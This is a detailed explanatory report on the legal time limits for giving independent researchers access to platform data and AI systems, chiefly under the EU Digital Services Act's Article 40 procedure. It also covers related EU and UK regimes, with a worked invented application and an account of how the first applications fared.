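# Statutory deadlines for giving independent researchers access to platforms and AI systems

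## What an access deadline is and which laws set one

An access deadline is a fixed time within which a company, or the authority that supervises it, must open data or systems to an outsider. Most rules that set one are recent. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 regulation of online services, entitles approved researchers to data from the largest platforms and search engines. The European Health Data Space will provide similar access to medical records, and EU payments law already requires banks to share account data when a customer agrees. McNally (2025), in *Data Access for Research*, calls the DSA's Article 40 the first mandate anywhere for research access to data from social media platforms and search engines. Whether access deadlines would suit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a newer question, and a harder one because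 a developer may replace the model under study within months.

All of these laws address the same problem, which is that the company under study holds the evidence. Born in Bradford, a British research programme on health and wellbeing, can ask children how long they spend online each day. Megan Wood, who works with its data, points out in the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce's *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026) that the answers don't show what the children saw there. The platforms have that information. The Taskforce, a small expert group on research access in the UK, adds that lawsuits have uncovered internal evidence of harm that companies do not routinely share with researchers.

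For years researchers relied on the companies' permission. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025) describes this access as a matter of goodwill or personal relationships. Companies could also end it. X, formerly Twitter, withdrew its free data interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In its *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access*, CSMaP, a research group at New York University, told the UK's communications regulator that in its experience platforms often share only part of the data or revoke a tool "with minimal notice". DSIT, the UK government department for science and technology, acknowledged in an impact assessment that platforms had no obligation in Britain to share such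 data.

A legal right of access needs a time limit because a company that can't refuse access could still delay it. For a researcher with a two-year grant, or one who wants to study an election before the next one, a delay can have the same effect as a refusal.

### The five parts of a deadline

A deadline sets the period that a law allows for one step, from a defined starting event to a defined act. To judge how useful a deadline is, a reader has to find five things in the law.

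1. The starting event. The period may run from the day the researcher applies, or from the day an authority accepts the application as complete. Authorities have good reason to prefer the later date, since they cannot judge half an application. It also means that a request for one more document can put off the start.
2. Who must act. Access to sensitive data usually takes two steps by two bodies: an authority approves the project, and then the company hands over the data. A limit on the authority does not bind the company.
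3. The length. Many laws count in working days, which leave out weekends and public holidays, so that 80 working days come to about 16 weeks. Someone who reads the figure as calendar days will expect an answer more than a month too early.
4. What pauses or extends it. Common grounds are a question to the applicant, an objection by the company, or a clause for complex cases. An extension that the authority can grant itself is, for planning purposes, part of the limit.
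5. What follows if somebody misses it. A company may face a single fine or a periodic penalty payment, which grows with each day of delay. Fining a public authority makes less sense, because the money only moves from one public account to another. Lawmakers can instead choose deemed approval, under which an application counts as granted if the authority has not decided in time. They can also provide for nothing at all, and then the applicant's only remedy is a complaint or a lawsuit.

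A law can set a strict deadline for one step and no fixed deadline for the next. Suppose a law gives a regulator 30 working days from a complete application to decide, and requires the company to deliver the data "within a reasonable period" after approval. A researcher applies on Monday 1 June. The regulator asks for a missing security plan, receives it on 22 June, and starts counting. It approves the project on 3 August, the last permitted day. The company then has to locate the records, strip out names and build an export, and it delivers on 30 November. The researcher has waited 26 weeks, and the fixed limit covered only six of them. Three weeks passed before the count began and 17 after it ended. It would be hard to prove that anyone broke a rule, because a court would first have to decide what delivery period was reasonable.

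A second deadline (say, 20 working days for delivery, with a daily penalty afterwards) would close most of that gap. The law also has to define what counts as delivery, or a company can meet the deadline with a file that nobody can use. Experience with a separate DSA rule gives this worry some support. The rule requires companies to give researchers access without undue delay to data that is already public on their platforms. In its first year, according to Seiling and colleagues, researchers ran into inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data.

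### Four kinds of outsider

The laws differ in who gets access as well as how quickly. Four kinds of outsider matter here, and they differ mainly in who decides what to investigate and who can read the findings.

Independent researchers choose their own questions and normally publish their findings. Under the DSA, they become vetted researchers once a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the Act, has approved their project. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children's health. They can live outside the EU because, as Seiling and colleagues note, the Act's geographic limit applies only to the subject of the research.

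Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to have outside auditors check how they meet their obligations, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors may well see internal material that no university team would get, but the law sets their task in advance, which is to check compliance. An auditor can therefore find a risk assessment in order without learning whether the product harms teenagers.

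The government inspector can compel answers and inspect a company without its permission. Ofcom has such powers under the Online Safety Act 2023, the UK's main law on harmful online content, but they do not guarantee quick answers. In October 2026 Meta, TikTok and X were contesting Ofcom's requests for detailed figures on how they moderate content, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures*. The companies asked a London court to strike down the demands as "extremely onerous", according to Law360's *Ofcom Data Demand Exceeds Its Powers, Tech Giants Say*. Even if Ofcom wins, researchers do not automatically gain anything. The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce observes that these powers were not designed to give independent research systematic access.

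An external evaluator works outside the developer, testing its AI model or reviewing its claims about the model's safety. This work includes alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals and keeps to the limits its developer intends, including when it may detect that it is being tested. While a platform researcher mostly needs records of past events, an evaluator needs to run the model, often many times, and may need to see its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its training records or internal documents. Evaluators can also resemble any of the other three. A university team that buys ordinary access and publishes its findings resembles the researcher. A firm that the developer hires, on the developer's terms, is much closer to the auditor, whatever it calls itself.

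The UK's new law on research access defines independent research as research carried out "other than on behalf of a provider" of the service. An auditor paid by the provider does not meet that definition. An evaluator who accepts free access but works to their own plan probably does, though a contract that gave the company control over the questions or over publication would make this doubtful.

### The main regimes compared

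For each regime, the table gives the longest time limit that the law fixes in advance and the penalty for withholding access.

| Regime | Who receives access | Longest fixed time limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, internal platform data | Vetted researchers | 80 working days for the authority's decision; the authority then sets the platform's date case by case | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover; periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover |
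| DSA, public platform data | Researchers who meet the Act's conditions | None in days ("without undue delay") | As above |
| European Health Data Space (research access from 2029) | Holders of a data permit | Three months for the permit decision and three for delivery, each extendable by three | Daily penalties; fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover on data holders |
| EU payments law | Licensed firms acting with a customer's consent; researchers have no right of their own | None in days; banks answer through a live interface | Set by each member state |
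| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | None; the Commission sets a date in each request | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| UK Online Safety Act, research power | Independent researchers, once rules exist | None yet | None yet |

The deadlines and fines in the table often apply to different parties. The DSA's deadline of 80 working days applies to a public authority, while its fines apply to the platform, whose own deadline is set only in the authority's order. Among these regimes, only the health data space fixes in advance how many months the data holder may take. The AI Act has heavy fines, but it gives access only to the regulator and its chosen experts. An evaluator who wants to study a question the Commission has not asked cannot apply for access under the Act, so no deadline applies.

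### The United Kingdom: a power without a time limit

Britain's government has the power to create a right of access but has not yet used it. Section 125 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added section 154A to the Online Safety Act. This section allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that require online services to provide information for independent research into online safety. The Secretary of State has no duty to make these regulations and no date by which to make them.

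The section allows regulations to cover most of the five parts of a deadline, but it gives no figure for any of them. The regulations could let researchers apply for access and could provide for "researcher access notices" to be served on companies, so either event might start a period running. The duty to act could fall on the company, on Ofcom, or on a new body that the regulations create. The section also permits appeals, which could suspend a period. For enforcement, the regulations could include monetary penalties, powers of entry, inspection and audit, and criminal offences, with penalties no heavier than the Online Safety Act already sets for information offences. The section doesn't mention the length of a period, although the power to set procedure and the contents of notices looks wide enough to include a time limit. Whatever the minister decides, the regulations cannot require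 a company to breach data protection law or hand over legally privileged material.

Before making regulations, the minister must consult Ofcom, the Information Commissioner (the UK's data protection regulator), and representatives of both the services and the researchers. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the first set of regulations in draft. The power came fully into force on 20 August 2025. Asked about the outcome of the consultation, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government on 30 March 2026 that none had yet been published (Parallel Parliament, *Internet: Safety*, 2026). She promised an update "in due course". In June the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce complained of "little visible progress", and in early September Boutopoulou still described the consultation as forthcoming.

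In summer 2025, Ofcom's report *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services* set out three options for the government. Authorities could clarify what existing law already permits, Parliament could place new duties on the services and have a regulator enforce them, or an independent intermediary could manage access between services and researchers. Companies have a stake in which option is chosen and how broadly it applies. Project DisCo's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, which takes an industry view, warns of the "potentially very broad scope" of "online safety matters" and calls the EU's experience with its own rules fraught.

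The Taskforce has pressed for action from the other side. Smart Data Research UK's *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce* page makes clear that the group has no enforcement power; it can only recommend. Its final report, *A year of evidence*, came out on 9 September 2026 and proposes three routes to data, which Gardener (2026) summarises in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*:

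- Web scraping, the automated collection of public pages. Researchers already do this at some legal risk. The Taskforce wants clearer guidance soon and, Boutopoulou adds, a statutory safe harbour later.
- Data donation, in which users pass their own platform records to researchers. The report asks for common standards first and, in time, for continuous donation in place of one-off downloads.
- A statutory data intermediary, the most ambitious of the three. This independent body would help to accredit researchers, govern the data and run secure access to material that neither scraping nor donation can reach.

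Neither summary gives a number of days for any of these. The Taskforce's June report had come closer to an EU-style deadline, since it called for a statutory mechanism, in line with the DSA, through which accredited researchers could request data. It also gave no number of days, and its "clear timeline" was for the government to build the system.

Using an intermediary would change what a deadline has to cover. If companies had to send certain data to a secure repository at regular intervals, researchers would no longer need the company's cooperation for each application. They would wait in the intermediary's queue instead, which could well be faster. But fining the platform would not shorten that queue, so the regulations would also need a time limit for the intermediary and a consequence other than a fine for missing it. For data outside the repository, the company would still have to act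 on each request, so the problem of the second step would remain.

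## Applying for a platform's internal data in the EU, step by step

Two texts govern how vetted researchers obtain a platform's internal data. Article 40 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Article 40 Data access and scrutiny* reproduces in full, creates the right of access and limits the platform's grounds for objecting. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the required paperwork, the steps and most of the time limits. Researchers have been able to apply since it took effect on 29 October 2025.

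In this invented example, three researchers at the University of Porto suspect that a video platform changed its recommender (the system that picks what each user sees next) and that 15-year-olds then saw more videos about extreme dieting. Public pages can't settle the question, so the team needs records of what a sample of teenage accounts saw before and after the change, and the results of the company's own tests of it. The platform has its EU headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator will decide on the application.

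### What the team has to prove

The team files its application on the DSA data access portal, which the European Commission runs for researchers, coordinators and platforms. In the same application, the team requests both vetted researcher status and the data. The status covers only that project.

Article 40(8) sets seven conditions, and Article 8 of the delegated regulation lists the material that the coordinator will look for:

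- Affiliation. Each applicant must belong to a research organisation, and an employment contract can prove it. Such an organisation need not be a university. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from the media regulator that acts as Ireland's coordinator, accepts that some civil society groups doing scientific research in the public interest may qualify.
- Independence from commercial interests. The applicants sign a declaration about interests relevant to the project. Admitting to a conflict of interest does not cure it, according to the same guide.
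- Funding. The application names the funders, the amounts and the duration, and includes bids that are still under evaluation.
- Security. The team describes the risks to confidentiality and personal data, and the technical, legal and organisational measures it will take against them.
- Necessity and proportionality. The team justifies both the data and the period for which it wants them.
- Purpose. The research must help to identify or understand systemic risks in the EU, or to assess what the platform does about them.
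- Publication. The team commits itself to publishing its results free of charge within a reasonable time after the project ends.

The Porto team will have to do the most work on security and necessity. Teenagers' viewing records are personal data, so the application has to name a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and show that the team has assessed the risks. A formal data protection impact assessment is the obvious way to show this. The researchers also have to explain why they need individual histories rather than weekly totals, which would be less intrusive, and why they need six months of them.

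Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to check first whether publicly accessible data would meet their needs. If a platform already offers some of the data through another channel, applicants must justify requesting it again, for example by showing that the existing version is unreliable. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, points out that this could require researchers to check the quality of the platform's own research tool before they can apply for better data.

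The Irish regulator assesses documents only in English or Irish, so the team should translate its Portuguese employment contracts before it files.

### Asking for data that outsiders have never seen

The researchers have to specify the data they want, including the format and, where possible, the individual attributes, but they have never seen the platform's databases. To help them, the delegated regulation requires each platform to publish a data catalogue describing the data it holds, how it organises them and how it suggests giving access. The platform must update the catalogue regularly, in particular to reflect its risk assessments and audits.

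A catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may request data that it leaves out. Van de Kerkhof compares this to ordering a dish that isn't on a restaurant's menu, because researchers have to guess what data the platform can provide. The regulation's preamble gives examples of data that researchers can currently request, including individual histories of what users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, results of tests on new features, and records of changes to moderation systems. The Porto team can cite these examples for nearly all the data it wants.

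The scope of the right beyond such examples is less certain. Van de Kerkhof doubted in July 2025 whether it covered internal policy documents or inferred data (traits that a platform deduces about its users). The later Irish guide is more generous, allowing applicants to request any type of data if they meet the conditions. However, the guide is not legally binding, and a platform can still object.

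The regulation set no separate date for the first catalogues. In May 2026, almost seven months after the regulation took effect, platforms were still reporting on their work to make catalogues available, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

### Choosing a coordinator

The team can file with its home coordinator in Portugal or directly with the platform's coordinator in Ireland. If it files in Portugal, the Portuguese coordinator makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to the Irish coordinator, which must consider that assessment but does not have to follow it.

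Even well-prepared applicants have misread this arrangement. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team filed in the Netherlands and expected Dutch administrative law to apply (*If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). They learned that the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion and that Irish law governed the entire procedure.

Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will decide many of the applications. In September 2025 it was the deciding coordinator for 15 of the 25 services then on the EU's list, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025). In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Because the Irish regulator expects so many applications, it encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their home coordinators. A university outside the EU has no home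 coordinator and must apply in the platform's country.

Filing at home may leave Ireland less time to decide. The 80 working days start when researchers submit the application, and the delegated regulation defines an application as one submitted to either coordinator. Portugal's assessment therefore seems to count towards the 80 days, and neither EU text sets a separate limit for it. If Ireland receives the file on working day 50, it has six weeks left to decide.

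The count probably begins at submission on the portal, which is how the Irish regulator counts in its own guide. Ireland's *Digital Services Act 2024* (Law Reform Commission, 2024), which shares its name with the EU act, treats the forwarded file as an application to the Irish regulator, so someone could argue that the count begins only when the file arrives. That argument looks weak because EU regulations prevail over national law.

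### The decision and the order to the platform

Within the 80 working days, the platform's coordinator must check the seven conditions and then either send the platform a reasoned request, which is an order to give these researchers these data, or tell the researchers why it will not. The period was shorter in the draft regulation. Van de Kerkhof presumes that the Commission lengthened it partly out of concern for overloaded coordinators, especially Ireland's.

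Starting the count at submission helps applicants, because the coordinator cannot delay the start by calling the file incomplete. Irish law still lets the regulator demand more information at any time before it decides and set a deadline for the answer. Neither the Irish provisions nor the delegated regulation pauses the 80-day count while the applicant replies. But a regulator that is short of time can refuse the application or give itself an extension, so a slow answer is still risky.

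A reasoned request must include the deadline for the platform to give access, the date access ends, the conditions of access and a summary of the project. The conditions may allow the platform to send the data to the university, but for minors' viewing histories the coordinator would more likely choose a secure processing environment, where the researchers can analyse the data but cannot take them away. The environment's operator must give each researcher a separate login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power for the project.

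The coordinator may ask data protection authorities or independent experts for advice before it decides. Researchers can propose conditions in their application, but after that they have no formal part in the discussion between the coordinator and the platform, as van de Kerkhof notes, even though a badly chosen method of access could spoil the study.

When the coordinator sends the request, it also publishes an overview on the portal, where later applicants can read what data other teams obtained and on what conditions. The portal does not publish refusals.

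### If the platform objects

The platform has 15 days from receiving the request to ask the coordinator to amend it. Under Article 40(5), it may argue only that it does not have access to the data, or that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets. In both cases it must propose another way to give access or other data that would serve the purpose.

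Suppose the company in the Porto case replies that it deletes detailed viewing records after 90 days, and offers daily totals for each age group. The coordinator must then consider whether the company has substantiated its claim and whether the data are permanently or only temporarily unavailable. If the company argues instead that the test results would expose trade secrets, the coordinator considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how well the secure environment already protects against it. Commercial interests do not automatically justify a refusal. The preamble to the delegated regulation treats them as a reason to change how the researchers get the data, for instance by tightening security.

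The coordinator has 15 days to decide. It can question both sides during that time, but this does not extend the deadline, and if they don't answer, it must decide on the information it has. This protects researchers from a platform that stalls. Van de Kerkhof's main worry about objections is that neither the coordinator nor the researcher has much opportunity to verify them, because the catalogue doesn't fully show what data the platform holds. The regulation allows the coordinator to consult an independent expert, but 15 days is very little time to appoint one, explain a company's data systems and get a considered opinion.

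A platform that disagrees with the decision has 5 working days to ask for mediation. The coordinator and the platform must then agree on a mediator and begin mediation within 20 working days of that request. The coordinator sets a time limit for the mediation of at most 40 working days. If the two sides reach an agreement, the coordinator takes it into account and changes the data request where appropriate. Otherwise, the coordinator's last decision on the amendment stands.

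A platform can request mediation to gain up to three months, but the coordinator can prevent most of that delay by declining mediation at the outset or ending it later. The platform must also pay all the costs. *Time To Deliver* (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, 2025) warns that platforms could use mediation to stretch the process to its full length. The warning is fair, but this works only if the coordinator agrees to take part. The coordinator must tell the researchers that the platform has asked for mediation and may invite them to join, but they cannot insist on being included.

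### Receiving the data

Once the researchers have access, the platform has 3 working days to report this to the coordinator. The coordinator can then compare the date in the report with the one in its request.

The platform must also provide what the researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks that explain each field and logs of changes to the system. A platform that delivered unlabelled data on time would therefore still be in breach. The platform may not hinder the research by restricting standard analytical tools or imposing its own rules on storage and deletion, unless the reasoned request mentions those restrictions.

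If a coordinator concludes after an investigation that researchers no longer meet the conditions for access, it must end their access after giving them a chance to respond. The coordinator also reports the names of vetted researchers and the purpose of their work to the European Board for Digital Services, on which all the national coordinators sit.

According to the Coimisiún na Meán guide, neither EU text expressly provides a way to add a colleague to an approved project or to extend access at the researchers' request, so each change requires a new application. If one of the Porto researchers leaves after a year, the replacement may have to wait another 80 working days. Each platform also requires a separate application. Comparing four platforms therefore takes four applications, possibly in more than one country, and the comparison can't begin until the slowest one is finished.

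### Adding up the time limits

Seiling and colleagues calculated that the whole process could take at most 175 working days: 80 for the decision, 30 for the request to amend and the answer to it, and 65 for mediation (5 to request it, 20 to begin and 40 to finish). Van de Kerkhof counted 150, excluding delays, leaving out the 25 working days before mediation starts.

The platform and the coordinator each have 15 calendar days, although both totals treat these periods as working days. Under the EU's general rule, set by the Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971), a period in days includes weekends and public holidays unless the law expressly excludes them or counts in working days. Article 40 does neither and gives only "15 days", while the delegated regulation specifies working days for its own limits.

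The limits set in working days add up to 145 (80 + 5 + 20 + 40), which is 29 weeks or 203 calendar days. The two 15-day periods, counted in calendar days, bring the corrected total to 233 days, or nearly eight months. Counting every limit in working days would give 35 weeks, or 245 calendar days, which is 12 days too long.

The table shows how an application proceeds if the team files it on a Monday, each step takes as long as the rules allow, and there are no public holidays.

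| Step | Who must act | Time limit | Calendar days since filing | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Platform's coordinator | 80 working days from submission | 112 | No sanction and no deemed approval |
| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days from receiving the request | 127 | The platform loses this chance to object |
| Answer the platform | Platform's coordinator | 15 days | 142 | No sanction |
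| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days from the answer | 149 | The platform loses the option |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Coordinator and platform together | 20 working days from the mediation request | 177 | No stated consequence |
| Finish the mediation | Coordinator and platform, with a mediator | At most 40 working days | 233 | The coordinator's decision stands |
| Give access | Platform | The date in the reasoned request | Varies | Fines are possible |
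| Report that access has begun | Platform | 3 working days after giving access | Varies | No stated consequence |

Public holidays lengthen the count slightly, but only if they are holidays in the place where somebody has to act. A Portuguese holiday, for example, doesn't delay the Irish decision. A period that would end on a weekend or a holiday runs to the end of the next working day.

The coordinator alone accounts for 127 of the 233 days and the platform alone for 22. The other 84 are for mediation, which the coordinator can refuse. A platform therefore can't cause much delay within these limits unless the coordinator cooperates. If the platform raises no objection, the procedure ends after the first 112 days and only the wait for the access date remains.

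For a team on a two-year grant, 233 days is almost a third of the grant period. Seiling and colleagues argue that a clear timeframe lets researchers plan their projects and funding bids around the wait. This is sensible, and probably means applying for the data before the grant begins. The rules permit this, since applicants may list funding that is still under evaluation. But a plan that treats 233 days, or 175 working days, as the longest possible wait could fail badly if access takes longer.

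### Why 233 days is not the maximum

The coordinator can extend the 80 working days, but it has to notify the researchers as soon as possible, explain the delay and give a new date. The preamble gives transfers of data outside the EU and risks to the Union's security as examples of good reasons. The regulation sets no limit on the length of an extension and does not rule out a second one. Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether a coordinator extended the deadline because the case was difficult or because the coordinator was overwhelmed.

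Article 40(4) requires the platform to give access within a "reasonable period" that the coordinator specifies in its request. This might be three weeks in a simple case, or it might well be six months if the platform has to build a secure environment and extract two years of records. No rule caps the period. Because the request must give a date, a late platform can't defend itself by arguing about what "reasonable" means. When researchers apply, they can't know what the date will be. If the coordinator later amends the request, it may also set a new period.

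The 233-day figure is also based on the assumption that the platform gives no access until mediation ends. The regulation does not expressly suspend the access date during mediation, but it makes the coordinator's decision the basis for "further steps in the process" once mediation fails, which suggests that those steps wait. A coordinator could avoid the doubt by setting an access date that leaves time for an objection.

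Court proceedings can disrupt any of these steps. Mediation does not prevent the parties from suing before, during or after it. According to the Irish guide, the EU texts give platforms no express right to appeal against a reasoned request or to refuse one. National law may provide such rights. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a briefing from an Irish law firm, advises that a platform which believes a researcher is entitled to no data at all may need to use the appeal routes in Ireland's Broadcasting Act, and would have little time to do so. The time limits in the DSA and the delegated regulation would not bind the court hearing the case. Matheson expects case law to develop quickly, given the interest among researchers and the number of platforms in Ireland.

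### When the regulator is late

The delegated regulation provides for neither a penalty nor automatic approval if the 80 working days pass without a decision. It requires a notice with reasons and a new date, but sets no consequence for failing to send that notice or for the coordinator missing the 15-day deadline to answer a platform.

Automatically approving overdue applications could release the viewing records of thousands of teenagers to a team whose security nobody had checked, and it would leave open how the platform should deliver them. Lawmakers could have chosen a milder remedy, either capping the extension or sending overdue applications to another authority.

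Irish law doesn't provide a remedy for an applicant who has received no decision. An applicant can ask for a review only after receiving a refusal, and must do so within 14 days. An independent reviewer then looks at the decision "as soon as is practicable" and may recommend that the regulator reconsider it, but the regulator makes the final decision. The statute's complaints procedure doesn't help either, because it covers failures by online services, not by the regulator. If a complaint concerns a platform's duties under Article 40, the regulator may pass it to the European Commission, which has ultimate responsibility for making platforms comply.

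The only remaining remedy is under the general law on public bodies. An applicant could ask the Irish High Court to order the regulator to decide, but few research grants would cover the cost. Even if the applicant won, the regulator could still refuse the application, and a new one would start another period of 80 working days.

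## What happened to the first applications

For the first 20 months after the DSA came fully into force, nobody could use this procedure. Article 40 left the technical conditions to a delegated act, a supplementary regulation adopted by the European Commission, and set no deadline for it. Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025) report in *Regulating pressing systemic risks* that the Commission first planned to adopt the act in the first quarter of 2024. In March 2024, the Irish regulator expected it to apply from that October. Instead, the Commission published a draft on 29 October 2024, received 109 comments and adopted the final text in July 2025. The act took effect on 29 October 2025.

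Several governments also missed their deadline. Every member state had to appoint a Digital Services Coordinator by 17 February 2024. On 7 May 2025, almost 15 months later, the Commission took Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to appoint one or to give it the powers it needed.

Romania annulled its 2024 presidential election after reports that a Russian disinformation campaign on TikTok had helped one candidate. Halil and colleagues recount that researchers wanted to use Article 40 to investigate, but the delayed procedure was not yet working.

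### Requests to all 27 national authorities

Halil and colleagues had tested the system while it was in this state. They drafted an application meant to satisfy each condition in Article 40(8), with proof of employment and a data management plan that their university's data protection officer had approved. They then sent a version to the coordinator in every member state, by email or web form because the portal did not exist yet. They requested only statistics on illegal content from 2018 to 2024, such as yearly removals by type and the median time to removal.

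The team sent six requests on 7 March 2024, each about a platform based in the recipient's own country, such as YouTube in Ireland or Amazon in Luxembourg. It sent the other 21 on 26 June, all about Wikipedia. Wikipedia had no EU base when the team chose it, and the Commission's website indicated that any coordinator could deal with it.

Twenty-five authorities replied, and none provided data. Cyprus and Romania did not reply even after a reminder. The paper gives the average time to a first reply as 18.7 days, although the dates in its table average about 22. Fifteen authorities replied within two weeks, including Italy and Portugal on the same day, while Greece, Poland and Spain took between 65 and 92 days.

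Ireland replied in one day, but only to say that it was waiting for the delegated act, a reason that 11 authorities gave. Luxembourg, Malta and Sweden promised to process the application but later withdrew the promise. Slovenia's regulator replied that national law on administrative procedure prevented it from handling a request in English. Twelve authorities pointed out that Wikipedia had meanwhile established itself in the Netherlands, while Latvia and Lithuania believed that it still had no base in the EU.

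The study took place before the procedure existed, so it can't show how well the authorities vet applications. Most of the requests also concerned a single service that most of the recipients turned out not to be responsible for. The 18.7 days therefore measure how quickly the authorities answered email and are a poor guide to how long access takes. The study is better evidence that the authorities were unready, because months after the law had fully taken effect, they disagreed about which of them was responsible and what they needed before they could start.

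It is debatable whether they had to wait. Halil and colleagues point out that, under the EU treaties, a delegated act may supplement only the non-essential parts of a law, so the essential parts of the right must already have been in the DSA. On that view, a coordinator could have begun checking applicants in 2024. But it would have had to order a platform to hand over data without any agreed rules on security or delivery, and the platform might well have gone to court. No authority tried this, and none resumed work on the application when the draft rules appeared, though the Dutch coordinator offered to keep it on file.

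The paper recommended a central portal, and sanctions for both platforms and coordinators that miss their time limits. The final regulation created the portal but included no sanctions for coordinators.

### How many applications the Irish regulator expected

While the rules were still in draft, Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed researchers to estimate how much work to expect. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) received 116 responses between March and May 2025. Of these researchers, 103 planned to apply within a year of the opening. They expected to submit 602 applications in total, with 448 in the first six months, including 317 about platforms based in Ireland.

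Their experience with the platforms' own access programmes helps to explain the interest. Of the 27 respondents who had used one, only two received all the data they requested, and nine received none.

The regulator called these figures indicative. The survey spread from one researcher to the next, so it probably reached the most interested people, and respondents could say they would file six applications without committing to any. The other answers suggested that many respondents were not ready to file even one. Only 16% had full funding for their plans, and 39% had access to a secure processing environment. Two-thirds thought an API (a direct software connection to the platform's data) would suit their research, whereas the regulator warned that sensitive data might require a secure environment. More than half named funding as a barrier, and 43% worried about legal or personal repercussions,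 or about their safety, if they did research on the platforms.

### An application filed on the first day

The application portal opened on 28 October 2025, a day before the regulation took effect, and Goanta and Iamnitchi's team filed that same day. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how hidden influencer marketing and political live streams on TikTok had amplified candidates in the Romanian election. Some of the data they requested was public but hard to get through TikTok's research tool. The rest was internal, including content that users had reported and the company's guidelines for enforcing its community standards.

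These applicants were probably better prepared than most. Two had gone through the Article 40 procedure with regulators and other interested parties in a pilot at the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research.

Ireland's regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, 114 calendar days after the team filed it. That is about 78 working days, excluding Irish public holidays, so the regulator met the 80-day limit.

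The application failed five of the seven conditions: affiliation, independence from commercial interests, security, necessity of the data, and publication. By elimination, it met the conditions on funding and purpose, so the regulator seems to have accepted that the team was studying a systemic risk.

At least one of the five failures was due to a formality. The researchers work full time at universities, which should be easy to prove, but they had sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept. The other failures are harder to judge from outside because the regulator has not published its reasons. The researchers concede that they had followed the standards for research grants, and found that a legal procedure demands much more evidence. They also admit that they applied too early, partly to test the process.

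They do not mention any chance to send translations before the rejection. Since the 80 days do not pause for missing documents, a small mistake could lead to rejection. A corrected application filed the day after the rejection would have had its own 80-day limit ending in mid-June 2026, almost eight months after the first filing.

This problem was foreseeable. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) began a trial of possible application procedures in October 2023, and the first recommendation in its report was to give researchers a way to update their applications.

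### Forty-nine applications and no approval

The European Commission announced after its meeting with the platforms that national coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after applications opened. Most sought data from social media companies on subjects such as illegal content, transparency in advertising and AI features. Respondents to the Irish survey alone had planned about nine times as many applications for the first six months.

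None of the 49 applications had led to access. Victor Alamercery, a case handler in the Commission's DSA team, said so publicly that week and added that regulators were getting closer after a difficult start (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In early June, the law firm Matheson noted that the Irish regulator had not yet issued a reasoned request to any platform, though the firm expected the first one soon.

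No application for internal data had been approved by the middle of September 2026. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants, gave a keynote on the DSA at a conference in Hamburg on 16 September. The media scholar Axel Bruns took notes on the talk and wrote of these applications, "None have been approved yet" (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). His report is second-hand, but it fits what the Commission and Matheson had said earlier in the year.

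An application filed as late as 19 May would have reached the limit of 80 working days on about 10 September. The basic period had therefore run out for all 49 applications by the time Weller spoke. Unless the applicants had withdrawn an application, the coordinators must have refused it, extended the time for it or missed the limit. Nobody has published how many applications fall into each group, so outsiders cannot calculate a typical waiting time or how often the authorities keep to the limit. Only the TikTok application has public dates.

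An approval may have followed since September. It would appear on the Commission's portal.

### Why no application had succeeded

Regulators say the work is difficult and they are doing it carefully. Coimisiún na Meán says it aims to assess applications rigorously while respecting the rights of everyone connected with the data, and it warned in 2025 that applying would take considerable effort. Alamercery attributed the improvement to better guidance and peer support. Weller also described coordinators who read applications very closely and go through several rounds with researchers before considering approval.

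Researchers agree that the standard of proof is high, but they attribute more of the trouble to the procedure. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) predicted in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that the first requests would be slow because the parties expect different things. Researchers care about method and openness, whereas regulators and university data protection officers worry about liability and may impose restrictions that the law does not require. Several of the team had seen these discussions first-hand while working with the Commission and national coordinators in the European Research Council's pilot.

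#### Weak applications

The applicants were partly to blame, as Goanta and Iamnitchi say of their own case. They came to see an Article 40 request as an application by a university, even though it carries a researcher's name. It needs lawyers, security staff and data protection officers from the start. A team spread over two universities also needs a contract between the universities that sets out who is liable if data leak.

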